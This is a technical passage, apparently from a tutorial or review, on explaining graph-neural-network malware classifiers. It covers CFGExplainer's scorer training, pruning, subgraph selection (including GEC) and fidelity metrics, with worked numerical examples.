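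The scorer uses the same weights for every block, and each update combines the gradients from all blocks in the batch. The scores of blocks with similar embeddings therefore rise or fall together. This lets the scorer generalise to new programs, but a block can also score highly because similar blocks were useful elsewhere.

The sigmoid slows some of these movements because it multiplies each gradient by $\Psi_j(1 - \Psi_j)$, which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a score of 0.99. A score that gets close to 0 or 1 early in training is therefore slow to change later.

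A low score can mean that a block made the program look like a different family, since scaling up its embedding would then raise the loss. But a block that doesn't affect Θc's output has a gradient of zero, so training doesn't lower its score, and it can keep a high score by accident. The gradients for all nodes also shrink as Θc becomes confident in the right label, so the scores largely stop changing once it predicts well, whatever the ranking is by then.

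### Why the loss doesn't determine the ranking

Very different rankings can achieve the same loss in Herath and colleagues' method. Their paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the loss and architecture they published, as the argument below shows.

If the scorer gives every node a score of 0.5, Θc receives every embedding at half its size, and doubling the weights in its first layer cancels the scaling exactly. Θc can therefore do as well with equal scores as it could on the original embeddings.

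The target's Φc is a single linear layer over all the node embeddings. If Θc receives the embeddings as one long list and uses ReLU in its hidden layers, it has enough units to copy the 12 class scores that Φc computes. Multiplying those scores by a large constant before the softmax then brings the probability of the target's label as close to 1 as desired. The loss therefore approaches zero, its minimum, even though Θc does not rank the nodes.

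Unequal scores have the same problem. Consider three blocks with the one-dimensional embeddings 1, 2 and 4, and two possible scorers:

| Embedding z | Score z/(1+z) | Weighted embedding | Score 1/√(1+z) | Weighted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.45 | 1.79 |

Both scorers keep the three blocks distinguishable but rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the target labels a program malicious whenever it contains a block with an embedding above 3. Θc can reproduce every label by checking for a weighted embedding above 2.25 with the first scorer, or above 1.5 with the second. The loss is equally low with both, but an analyst who reads only the top-ranked block would find the decisive one with the first scorer and an irrelevant one with the second.

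Real embeddings constrain the scores even less. Multiplying a 128-dimensional vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so two embeddings that point in different directions stay distinguishable whatever scores they get. Some weighted embeddings might still be harder for Θc to classify, since it has limited capacity and limited training. But this would favour embeddings that are easy to learn from, which may not be those of the blocks the target used.

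Herath and colleagues say that their scores directly capture the importance of the embeddings, while attention weights, the learned weights that many neural networks apply to parts of their input, can be ambiguous. They cite *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which traces this ambiguity to the extra information that the weights themselves can carry to later layers. CFGExplainer's scores could likewise carry the label, a failure known as label encoding, because Θc receives the product of each score and embedding.

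### What training tends to find

Among scorers with a low loss, gradient descent tends to favour those that give useful embeddings higher scores. At the start, Θc hasn't yet learned to compensate for the scores, so raising the score of a useful embedding has an immediate effect. Training repeatedly raises the score of an embedding pattern that identifies Zbot in dozens of programs, while its changes to the scores of incidental blocks partly cancel out. The scorer's small size also makes it hard for it to memorise arbitrary scores for individual programs.

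Related models show that this can work. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested self-explaining classifiers, which learn scores as part of their own predictions. One, a graph attention network, learned its edge scores from the classification loss alone. On four benchmarks with known answers, it ranked a correct edge above an incorrect one between 83.5% and 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. However, that network learned its embeddings and scores together, whereas CFGExplainer must use embeddings that the target learned without any scorer.

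*Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) reports less encouraging results. One task was to count the green nodes in random graphs of red, green and blue nodes, so a good scorer should rank the green nodes highest. Scorers trained only on the counting task ranked a green node above a red or blue one between 67% and 79% of the time, averaged over 100 runs for each model. Scorers trained directly on the correct node scores did so at least 99.8% of the time.

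One model trained only on counting got 100% of the counts right on graphs of the size it had trained on, but its ranking figure was only 79%. On larger graphs, its accuracy fell to 11%. The model ranked poorly despite its low training loss, as the argument about CFGExplainer's loss would lead us to expect.

Knyazev and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the scorer's random starting weights, and they never saw a model recover from a bad start, even with longer training. They describe a circular problem in which learning good scores and learning which nodes matter each depend on the other. In their models, a low score also weakens the updates to the layers that compute the node's features.

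CFGExplainer's embeddings are fixed, but the same problem can arise in Θc. The updates to the first-layer weights applied to node j's embedding are proportional to $\Psi_j$. If an important block starts with a low score, Θc is slow to learn how to use it, so training does little to raise the block's score.

Adding a hidden layer to the scorer may help. When Knyazev and colleagues added one with 32 units, the scorer's ranking figure on the counting task rose from 67% to 91%, but with a standard deviation of 21 points across runs. An engineer should therefore train several scorers from different random starts and compare their rankings. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared the six highest-ranked edges from different runs on a synthetic dataset. Explanations from two runs differed on an average of 4.39 edges for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer.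 Scorers that agree could still share the same mistake, so the engineer also has to check how the target responds to the highlighted blocks.

### Adding a penalty

The published loss doesn't reward low scores, so an obvious change is to add terms that do:

$$L' = L + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Psi_j + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H(\Psi_j), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is the loss for one program with n real blocks. The β term is a size penalty that favours a low average score. The γ term is an entropy penalty that pushes each score towards 0 or 1, because H is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. GNNExplainer uses both kinds of penalty. *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (2026) applies GNNExplainer to a network that predicts solutions to control problems, and includes terms that favour small explanations and terms that push the mask values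 to 0 or 1.

GNNExplainer evaluates the masked graph with the fixed target model. CFGExplainer trains the surrogate Θc along with the scores, so training can lower the penalties on the scores without learning to rank the nodes. If every score falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the first-layer weights of Θc grow tenfold, the predictions stay the same and the nodes remain tied, but the size penalty falls by 90% and the entropy penalty by about 70%.

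Penalizing large weights in Θc discourages this. Another option is to use each score as the probability of keeping the embedding in each round of training. A block with a score of 0.05 would be absent in 19 rounds out of 20, and rescaling in Θc could not restore it.

Tai and colleagues varied the strength, β, of a size penalty in a self-explaining classifier on a synthetic benchmark. Accuracy stayed at about 95–97% under weak penalties, then fell to 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. Under the strong penalties, even the scores of the important edges became sensitive to changes in the surrounding graph. They also cite earlier work showing that choosing β by validation accuracy can make the penalty too weak, leaving redundant edges in the explanation. For CFGExplainer, this suggests choosing β by how well the resulting subgraphs preserve the target's prediction, with surrogate agreement as a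 secondary check.

Even a well-tuned penalty can't guarantee a meaningful ranking. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* for five self-explaining classifiers, including some with penalties on their explanations. Their theorem assumes that every graph contains the same set of uninformative nodes, one for each class. A scorer can work out the label from the real evidence, then highlight only the node assigned to that label. The classifier makes no errors because it only has to recognise that node, but the explanation contains none of the evidence. The theorem doesn't cover CFGExplainer, but start-up code that a compiler inserts into every program could serve as the uninformative nodes there.

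### Training the scores on the target's responses

Knyazev and colleagues propose a remedy that gives the scorer something to learn from besides the label. They first train a network without a scorer, then remove one node at a time from each training graph and record how much the prediction changes. If y is the prediction for the whole graph and $y_i$ is the prediction without node i, the node's training score is

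$$\alpha_i = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

A second network then learns to reproduce these scores while learning the task. On the counting task, this raised the ranking figure to 99.9%. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the figure reached 96.5%, compared with 78% for the same model trained only on the labels.

For CFGExplainer, the target classifier could supply the predictions, which would tie the scores to the model the analyst wants to understand. This would require running the target once for every block of every training program. The largest program would need 7,352 runs, plus one on the full graph. Like any test that deletes one block at a time, the method would also give low scores to two blocks that can substitute for each other.

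### Padding and the order of blocks

Padding gives a program with 100 blocks another 7,252 empty nodes. If the target's graph layers add a constant to their outputs, as most implementations do by default, the empty nodes all have the same nonzero embedding. The scorer scores them, and Θc receives them along with the real blocks. Averaging the scores over all 7,352 nodes would leave the size penalty with almost no effect for this program, because giving every real block a score of 1 would add only 0.014 to the average. The modified loss therefore counts only real blocks in n.

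An engineer can exclude padding from the surrogate by setting the padding's scores to zero. But the target still receives the padding, and its output may depend partly on the amount, which indicates the program's size. If the surrogate then agrees with the target less often, the target may be using size, which a ranking of real blocks can't show directly.

Herath and colleagues don't state how Θc combines the 7,352 weighted embeddings. The fixed graph size suggests that it joins them into one long vector, which would give its first layer about 60 million weights. Joining them would also make Θc depend on the order of the blocks, as the target's linear layer ordinarily does, so this is worth checking in their published code (dherath/CFGExplainer on GitHub) before reusing it.

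A trained scorer gives the same embedding the same score at every position. But it learned its scores through Θc, so it may have learned to give higher scores to blocks that were useful only because they tended to appear at a particular position. The engineer can test for this by shuffling a program's blocks, reordering the rows and columns of A and the rows of X to match, and checking whether the predictions of Θc and the target change.

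A sum or average would remove Θc's dependence on order, but the surrogate then couldn't exactly copy a target that depends on order. Shuffling programs during training causes a similar problem unless the engineer recomputes the target's label after each shuffle.

### Holding out programs

Herath and colleagues don't report holding out any programs from the explainer's training. With up to 60 million weights and only 1,056 programs, Θc could memorise the labels with almost any node scores. The loss would then fall to near zero and the scores would stop changing before the scorer had learned much.

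Measuring surrogate agreement on held-out programs would reveal this kind of memorisation. A second Θc, trained with every score fixed at the same value, provides a helpful baseline. If this baseline agrees with the target just as often, the agreement is no evidence that the scorer has learned anything useful.

Malware families contain many near-copies of the same program. If one copy is in the surrogate's training set and another is in the held-out set, the surrogate can do well by memorising, so near-copies should stay on the same side of the split. Ideally, the held-out programs should also be new to the target, because its embeddings may separate the classes more cleanly on programs it was trained on.

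The dataset has 88 programs per class, so holding out a fifth leaves about 18 per class for evaluation, and one program changes a family's agreement figure by almost six percentage points. An engineer who also uses held-out programs to choose β or the number of training rounds needs another set for the final evaluation, which makes the groups even smaller. Cross-validation, which repeats the training with a different fifth held out each time, uses all the programs for evaluation but requires five training runs. Herath and colleagues report that training took 2 hours and 11 minutes, so five runs would take about 11 hours.

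## Turning node scores into a ranking and a subgraph

The simplest way to rank the blocks is to sort them by their scores from the scorer. Herath and colleagues instead delete the lowest-scoring blocks in batches, rescore the remaining blocks after each batch, and use the reversed order of deletion as the ranking.

### Pruning in rounds

The engineer first chooses a step size, which is the percentage of the program's blocks to remove in each round. It has to divide 100 evenly. Padding doesn't count towards the percentage, so a 10% step removes 10 blocks per round from a 100-block program. Each round does the following:

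1. Save the current adjacency matrix A.
2. Compute the node embeddings of the current graph, $Z = \Phi_e(A, X)$.
3. Score every node, $\Psi = \Theta_s(Z)$.
4. Find the lowest-scoring block that is still in the graph, add it to the removal list, and set its row and column in A to zero. This deletes its outgoing and incoming edges.
5. Repeat step 4, without rescoring, until the round has removed its share of blocks.

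The last round removes all the remaining blocks, so the removal list contains every block in the program. Reversing the list puts the most important block first. Reversing the order of the saved matrices gives a series of nested subgraphs, from the smallest to the full graph.

The procedure uses only Φe and Θs, not the target's classifying part, Φc, so it will keep pruning even if the target's predicted label would change after the first round.

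Anyone reimplementing the pseudocode has to fill in a few details. Step 1 must save a copy of A, because later rounds would otherwise erase the saved subgraphs. The pseudocode also doesn't round the number of blocks to remove per round, which is 5.7 for 57 blocks and a 10% step. Rounding down to 5 removes only 50 blocks in ten rounds and leaves the seven most important blocks out of the ranking. It is safer to calculate how many blocks should remain after each round and remove blocks until that number is left.

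When two blocks tie, the search removes the one it finds first, so the block earlier in the node list ranks lower. Herath and colleagues consider identical scores very unlikely because real control flow graphs are complex, but pruning simplifies the graph. Once two blocks have lost all their neighbours, they get the same score if their twelve feature counts match, which is plausible for very short blocks.

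### A ten-block example

The scores below are invented. The program has ten blocks, a to j, and the step size is 20%, so each round removes two blocks. A dash marks a removed block.

| Block | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Rank if sorted once | Rank with rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.44 | – | – | – | 2 | 7 |
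| c | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.52 | – | – | 4 | 6 |
| e | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | – | 5 | 4 |
| f | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.72 | – | 6 | 3 |
| g | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.57 | – | – | 7 | 5 |
| h | 0.38 | 0.35 | – | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| i | 0.21 | – | – | – | – | 9 | 9 |
| j | 0.12 | – | – | – | – | 10 | 10 |

Round 1 removes j and i. Suppose both have edges into b, and b's high score came mostly from features that the graph layers passed to it from them. Without them, b's score falls from 0.85 to 0.44, and round 2 removes b and h. Sorting once by the first column would have ranked b second. The top 40% of blocks is {a, b, c, d} with a single sort but {c, a, f, e} with rescoring, so the two explanations share only half their blocks.

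### Sorting once or rescoring

Both methods' scores for b are defensible. In the full graph, b's embedding contains something that the scorer rates highly. But an analyst who receives block b without i and j doesn't see the evidence behind that rating, and the target computes a different embedding for b when it runs on the subgraph. Rescoring keeps the scores consistent with the remaining graph.

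It can also make things worse. If the real evidence was the combination of i, j and b, the best response would have been to keep all three, which the algorithm can't do because it never restores a block. The scorer was also trained only on complete programs, so the embeddings it scores in later rounds, which come from heavily pruned graphs, may be out of distribution.

Rescoring also misses dependencies between distant blocks. A removal can change a block's score only if it happens within four hops of that block. The block's embedding covers three hops, and the fourth matters because each layer's weights depend on the neighbours' degrees. If two distant routines can substitute for each other as evidence, removing one does not change the other's score, even though the target now depends completely on the one that remains.

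Herath and colleagues don't compare rescoring with a single sort. An engineer can easily run both on the same programs and check which method's subgraphs better preserve the target's prediction.

### What the step size costs and buys

A single sort is the same as a step size of 100%. Smaller steps let the scores respond to removals sooner, but each round requires another pass through the target's graph layers. Embeddings stored during training are reusable only in the first round.

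Herath and colleagues used 10% steps in their experiments and report an average of 3.9 minutes per explanation, compared with 6.4 for PGExplainer, 42.8 for GNNExplainer and 127.8 for SubgraphX. If embedding and scoring take most of the 3.9 minutes, 1% steps would take nearly 40 minutes. Some of the time is avoidable, because the pseudocode scans every remaining block to find each minimum. That takes about 27 million comparisons for a program with 7,352 blocks, while sorting the scores once per round needs fewer than a million.

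Saving the matrices also takes a lot of storage. One dense matrix for 7,352 nodes takes about 216 MB at four bytes per entry, so 1% steps would require more than 21 GB for a single program. The engineer can instead save only the ranking and the original A, and use them to rebuild a subgraph of any size.

The step size also limits how finely the procedure sorts the top of the ranking, where the analyst starts reading. With 10% steps on the largest program, a single round of scoring orders the top 735 or so blocks. Getting that final group down to 20 blocks with equal steps would take hundreds of rounds. An engineer could instead remove a fifth of the *remaining* blocks each round, which leaves fewer than 20 of the 7,352 blocks after 27 rounds and makes the smallest cuts at the end.

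### What a deleted block leaves behind

The algorithm deletes a block's edges but leaves its row in the feature matrix X unchanged. This matters if the target classifier's layers use self-edges, as the standard graph convolutional layer does, because they still process the features of a block with no neighbours.

The earlier row of three blocks, a–b–c, shows the effect. Only a has the feature 1, and the values below are taken after two layers.

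| Deletion | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Block a, edges only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Block a, features only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block b, edges only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Block b, features only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

Deleting a's edges raises a's value from 0.42 to 1, because a no longer shares its feature with b. Deleting b's edges gives the same result, so a classifier that reads all three positions can't distinguish the two deletions.

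The leftover features don't affect later rounds of pruning, because a block without edges sends nothing to other blocks and the search for the lowest score skips blocks already removed. They can affect the prediction when someone runs the target on a saved subgraph, because the Φc of Herath and colleagues reads the embeddings at all 7,352 positions, including those of deleted blocks. If the layers use self-edges, the 80% of blocks deleted to make a "top 20%" subgraph can still contribute their instruction counts to the prediction, and some of the 70% accuracy at that size could come from blocks outside the explanation.

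Without self-edges, a deleted block would have the same constant embedding as padding, whatever its features. A readout that skips deleted blocks would also keep their features from affecting the prediction. Herath and colleagues don't say in the paper whether their layers use self-edges, so anyone reusing their code should check this setting and whether the code masks the feature matrix X anywhere.

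The simplest fix is to also zero the deleted block's row in X, which makes the block identical to a padding node. The engineer can then compare the target's predictions with and without the fix. The engineer can also delete every edge in the program and leave X unchanged. If the target often still predicts the original label, the remaining features alone are enough to identify the class.

Even then, some information about deleted blocks remains. X still contains each retained block's original count of outgoing edges, including edges to deleted successors. Removing this information requires recalculating the count from the pruned graph.

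In SubgraphX, by contrast, Yuan and colleagues set the features of excluded nodes to zero but keep their edges, because GNNs are very sensitive to structural changes. An excluded node can therefore still pass information between its neighbours. In the last row of the table, b passes a's feature on to c exactly as before.

### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

CFGExplainer keeps a node-induced subgraph, which is a set of nodes and every edge between them. An edge-induced subgraph is a set of edges and the nodes at their ends. In *EiG-Search*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for choosing edges. Node selection can't leave out an edge between two selected nodes. In a control flow graph, for example, an "if" without an "else" has edges from the test to the body, from the body to the code after it, and from the test straight to that later code. Selecting all three blocks keeps all three edges,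 while edge selection can keep just the path through the body if the classifier relied on that path.

Their other argument is that node selection can produce isolated nodes, which are hard to interpret. They define the "intuitiveness" of an explanation as the share of its connected components that contain at least one edge, and prove that edge-induced subgraphs always score at least as high as node-induced ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, because every component of an edge-induced subgraph has an edge, so the share is always 1. The proof is not evidence about what people find intuitive. An isolated atom in a molecule may be uninformative, but a basic block is a piece of code, and an analyst can often learn something from one block alone.

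Node selection is useful in malware analysis because it gives the analyst a list of blocks to read. Edge selection makes more sense when the order of execution matters, as when a decryption loop is followed by a jump into the decrypted code. The scorer doesn't produce edge scores, but the engineer can derive them, for example by giving each edge the lower of its two blocks' scores, so that an edge ranks highly only if both blocks do.

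### Greedy Edge-wise Composition

Explainers that score edges usually keep the highest-scoring ones, wherever they are in the graph. In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) call this top-edge selection and object that it often leaves several disconnected fragments. Control flow graphs are typically connected, so a classifier trained on them may perform poorly on fragments. Low accuracy could then be due to the subgraph's unfamiliar shape rather than a bad choice of edges.

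They propose Greedy Edge-wise Composition (GEC), which grows one connected subgraph:

1. Select the edge with the highest weight, along with its two nodes.
2. Among the unselected edges that touch a selected node, find the one with the highest weight.
3. Add that edge and, if its other node is new, that node too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subgraph has k edges.

Serra and Niepert (2022) had already used a similar greedy algorithm in *L2xGNN*, a method for building GNNs that select their own explanations. They describe the problem as finding the connected subgraph with k edges and the greatest total weight. A greedy search doesn't always find this subgraph. The following example uses six blocks in a row, p to u, with invented weights and k = 3.

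| Edge | Weight | Top-edge selection | GEC | Best connected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p–q | 0.95 | yes | yes | no |
| q–r | 0.40 | no | yes | no |
| r–s | 0.15 | no | yes | yes |
| s–t | 0.90 | yes | no | yes |
| t–u | 0.85 | yes | no | yes |
| Total weight | | 2.70 | 1.50 | 1.90 |

GEC starts at p–q and can only move right, so it adds the two weakest edges in the row and stops just before the strong ones. Starting from s–t would have given a higher total. Running GEC from several high-weight edges and keeping the best result can reduce this problem.

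GEC also guarantees only that a subgraph's nodes are connected, not that each can reach every other by following the edges' directions. Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe the subgraphs as "strongly connected", which in graph theory means that they can. If two blocks both jump to a third, GEC can join all three, although execution may have no way to get from one of the two to the other.

### What forced connection adds

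In the row of six blocks, q–r and r–s are in GEC's explanation mainly because of their position. An analyst who doesn't know this may spend time looking for malicious behaviour in block r.

Lu and colleagues use a more realistic example, the molecule p-dinitrobenzene, which is a carbon ring with an NO₂ group on each of two opposite sides. The task is to decide whether a molecule contains any NO₂ group. The evidence is the two separate groups, which have four bonds in total. Joining them by the shortest route adds five bonds, so more than half of the bonds in a connected explanation would be irrelevant to the task. A smaller connected explanation would have to omit one of the groups.

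Requiring the subgraph to be connected helps when the evidence is a single structure. Serra and Niepert found that connected subgraphs gave better explanations of chemical classifiers. Without the constraint, their method always selected the NO₂ groups but sometimes missed the carbon rings, which are also associated with mutagenicity. In malware, the evidence could be in one place or several. A decryption loop is a compact structure, while a program that steals passwords in one routine and sends them out in another may have evidence in two distant parts of the graph.

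Another way to get a connected explanation is to add nodes in rank order until the subgraph is connected. *GraphXAIN* (2024), which turns GNN explanations into written narratives, gives an example from a network of basketball players linked by Twitter interactions. GNNExplainer's seven most influential nodes for one player's predicted salary class were not all connected. Connecting them took at least 14 nodes, and the larger subgraph was harder to interpret.

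In SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues keep candidates connected by retaining only the largest piece when removing a node splits a graph. Removing one block can therefore also discard a five-block routine which that block connected to the rest of the program. The search can avoid that branch if the remaining piece scores badly, but no candidate can contain both the routine and the larger piece without the connecting block.

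Shokouhinejad and colleagues report that the target was more accurate on GEC subgraphs than on top-edge subgraphs for every explainer they tested. This supports their concern about fragments, but it doesn't show that GEC finds better evidence, since connected subgraphs may do better simply because they look more like the training data. An engineer could test this by running the same growth procedure with random edge weights. If the resulting subgraphs also preserve the label well, much of GEC's advantage comes from their connectedness.

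A sensible compromise is to select the top-ranked blocks, then add the blocks needed to connect them and display those in a different colour. An analyst can then see how the top-ranked blocks connect without mistaking a connecting block for evidence.

### Choosing and reporting the size

A fixed percentage is easy to apply but works poorly for some programs. The top 20% is 20 blocks in a 100-block program, which an analyst can read in one sitting, but 1,470 blocks in a program with 7,352. The amount of evidence may also have little to do with program size. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with nitrobenzene, which has one NO₂ group, and p-dinitrobenzene, which has two, so their correct explanations differ in size.

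Their method chooses the size separately for each graph. It ranks the edges, builds a subgraph from the top k for every k from 2 to one less than the number of edges, and keeps the one that maximises Fid+ − Fid−. Writing $f$ for the target's probability of its original prediction, $S$ for the subgraph and $G \setminus S$ for the rest of the graph, the objective simplifies to

$$\big(f(G) - f(G \setminus S)\big) - \big(f(G) - f(S)\big) = f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$$

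The best size is therefore the one at which the kept part supports the prediction most strongly relative to the discarded part. If several sizes tie, the method keeps the smallest, because it replaces its current choice only when the score improves.

A larger subgraph can score worse than a smaller one. Suppose NO₂ groups indicate class A and carbon rings indicate class B. Removing the NO₂ bonds from a molecule lowers the probability of A. Also removing some of the ring's bonds weakens the evidence for B, so the probability of A may rise again. A search that starts with a large subgraph and stops shrinking it when the score first drops could therefore miss a smaller, better one.

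Lu and colleagues also added their size search to five other ways of scoring nodes or edges, and it consistently improved the fidelity of the explanations. But some improvement was almost certain, because the search selects the size that maximises the same fidelity measure they used to evaluate the results.

On a graph with 13,576 edges, trying every size would take about 27,000 runs of the target, two for each candidate. Trying ten or twenty sizes is usually enough to find the right range. An engineer who cares mainly about sufficiency can instead take the smallest subgraph on which the target still predicts the original label, ideally after checking that the label also holds at slightly larger sizes.

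Reported explanation sizes need a unit, either nodes or edges. In a graph with 7,352 nodes and 13,576 edges, the top 20% of nodes is 1,470 nodes, while the top 20% of edges is 2,715 edges, which can touch up to 5,430 nodes. "Sparsity" is also ambiguous. Lu and colleagues use it for the share of the graph left out, while Shokouhinejad and colleagues use it for the share of edges kept, so a small explanation has high sparsity in the first paper and low sparsity in the second. Reporting the number of nodes, edges and disconnected pieces avoids the confusion.

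It is also better to show several subgraph sizes than one, because a single size can favour one explainer by chance, and the engineer may have picked it after looking at the results. Herath and colleagues evaluate their subgraphs at every 10% of the blocks. Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues (2024), who explain a malware classifier by keeping the top-weighted edges, do the same at every 10% of the edges. If the target recovers its label at 5% of the blocks, the evidence for that label is probably concentrated in a small part of the program. If recovery takes 60%, the evidence may be spread widely, or the ranking may be poor.

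Subgraphs of several sizes are most useful to an analyst when they are nested, as in CFGExplainer and GEC, because the analyst can start with the smallest and work outwards. Choosing the best connected subgraph separately at each size doesn't guarantee nesting. In the row of six blocks, the best single edge is p–q, but the best connected set of three edges doesn't contain it.

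## Measuring whether the subgraph preserves the prediction

Subgraph fidelity has two tests, and a subgraph can pass one and fail the other. For Fid−, the target classifier runs on the explanatory subgraph alone, which tests whether the subgraph is sufficient for the prediction. For Fid+, the classifier runs on the graph with that subgraph removed, which tests whether the subgraph is necessary.

### Fid+ and Fid−

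Both measures have a label form and a probability form. For N graphs $G_i$ with explanatory subgraphs $S_i$, the label form is

$$\text{Fid}^+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) = \hat{y}(G_i)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(S_i) = \hat{y}(G_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the target's predicted label, and each bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Fid+ is the share of graphs whose predicted label changes when the engineer removes the subgraph. Fid− is the share whose predicted label changes when only the subgraph remains.

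The probability form measures how far the target's confidence falls. If $f$ is the probability that the target gives to its original label, then

$$\text{Fid}^+_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big)$$

Suppose the target gives a program a 0.95 probability of being Zbot. This falls to 0.90 on the subgraph alone and to 0.55 on the rest of the program. The predicted label is Zbot in all three cases, so the program adds nothing to the sum of label changes for either Fid− or Fid+. In the probability form, it adds 0.05 to the sum for Fid− and 0.40 to the sum for Fid+, which shows that the subgraph mattered. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe the probability form as more sensitive.

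The probability form can also be negative. In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, SubgraphX had a Fid− of −0.11 on a dataset of tweets converted to graphs. On average, the target gave its original label a higher probability when it received only part of the graph, presumably because the missing words were evidence for other labels.

Some papers compare the target's predictions with the true label instead of its original prediction. *GInX-Eval* (2023) defines fidelity this way and takes the absolute value of each graph's change. The two versions differ on programs that the target misclassifies. Suppose the target labels a Zlob program as Zbot, and removing the subgraph changes the label to Rbot. Both labels are wrong, so comparing them with the true label shows no change, even though the prediction changed. The target's own label is the better reference here, as it was for training the surrogate.

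### A worked example with ten graphs

Suppose an engineer explains the target's predictions for ten graphs. The target still predicts the original label for seven graphs from the subgraph alone, and for six from what remains after the engineer removes the subgraph. Fid− is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and Fid+ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The characterization score, which comes from *GraphFramEx* (2022), combines the two results in a weighted harmonic mean:

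$$\text{Char} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid}^-}}, \qquad w_+ + w_- = 1$$

With equal weights, the ten graphs score 1/(0.5/0.4 + 0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.51. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two values, so a subgraph has to do reasonably well on both tests to score well. If Fid− were a perfect 0 but Fid+ only 0.1, the score would be 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

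The weights can change the score noticeably. An analyst who mainly wants a small subgraph that still identifies the malware family might set $w_-$ to 0.8, which raises the score for the same ten graphs to 0.61. A characterization score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the weights.

The score also doesn't show how many subgraphs were both sufficient and necessary. Seven of the ten graphs kept their label in one test and six in the other, so at least three kept it in both. For those graphs, the target predicted the same label from either part alone. Between one and four subgraphs were therefore both sufficient and necessary. The engineer can get the exact count from the same predictions, without running the target again.

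A score of 0.51 is also less impressive than it looks, because randomly chosen subgraphs can score almost as high. Suppose the target gives every incomplete graph the same label because all of them look unlike its training data. If there are two classes and the target predicts each for half of the full graphs, then half the graphs change label in each test. Fid+, Fid− and the characterization score are all 0.5, however the subgraphs were chosen. With twelve equally common classes, the same behaviour gives a score of 0.15.

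The engineer therefore needs to compare the score with those of random subgraphs of the same size, on the same target. This comparison doesn't remove every distortion from deletion, since Fid+ can be higher for the worse of two explanations. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports one test on a synthetic dataset in which explanations missing half of the correct edges had the highest Fid+.

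### Other names and swapped definitions

The same two tests appear under several names. In *BAGEL*, a benchmark for GNN explainers, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) call the probability forms "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency". The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a *low* value means the subgraph was sufficient. Kakkad and colleagues list a "probability of necessity", which is the label form of Fid+, and a "probability of sufficiency", which is 1 − Fid−.

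| Graph given to the target | Usual name | Name in *BAGEL* | Name in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the subgraph | Fid+ (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Probability of necessity (high is good) |
| Only the subgraph | Fid− (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Probability of sufficiency (high is good) |

Some papers also swap the definitions of Fid+ and Fid−. An appendix to *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) introduces Fid+ as the effect of removing important parts of the graph, but then describes it as a measure of how well the subgraph preserves the prediction and gives the formula for keeping only the subgraph. Its formula for Fid− is the one for removal. In an appendix to *GInX-Eval*, the formulas and the description in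 the text are correct, but the heading "Remove" is above the formulas for keeping the subgraph and "Keep" is above those for removing it.

Someone who copies the swapped formulas into code will get plausible but wrong results. In the example with ten graphs, Fid+ would become 0.3 and Fid− 0.4, giving a characterization score of 0.40 instead of 0.51. An almost perfect explanation would score near zero, because the swapped Fid+ would be close to 0 and the swapped Fid− close to 1. The error doesn't affect the main results of Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, which use a different measure.

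Submitting the whole graph as the explanation is a simple way to check an implementation of Fid−. The prediction stays the same, so Fid− must be exactly 0.

### Explanation size and the accuracy curve

The same check shows why fidelity is meaningless without the size of the explanation. The whole graph is always sufficient, but it tells the analyst nothing about where to look. Yuan and colleagues define sparsity as

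$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right)$$

where |S| and |G| are the numbers of nodes (or edges) in the subgraph and the full graph. An explanation that keeps 20% of the nodes has a sparsity of 0.8. They recommend comparing explainers only at equal sparsity, since keeping more of the graph tends to improve fidelity for any explainer.

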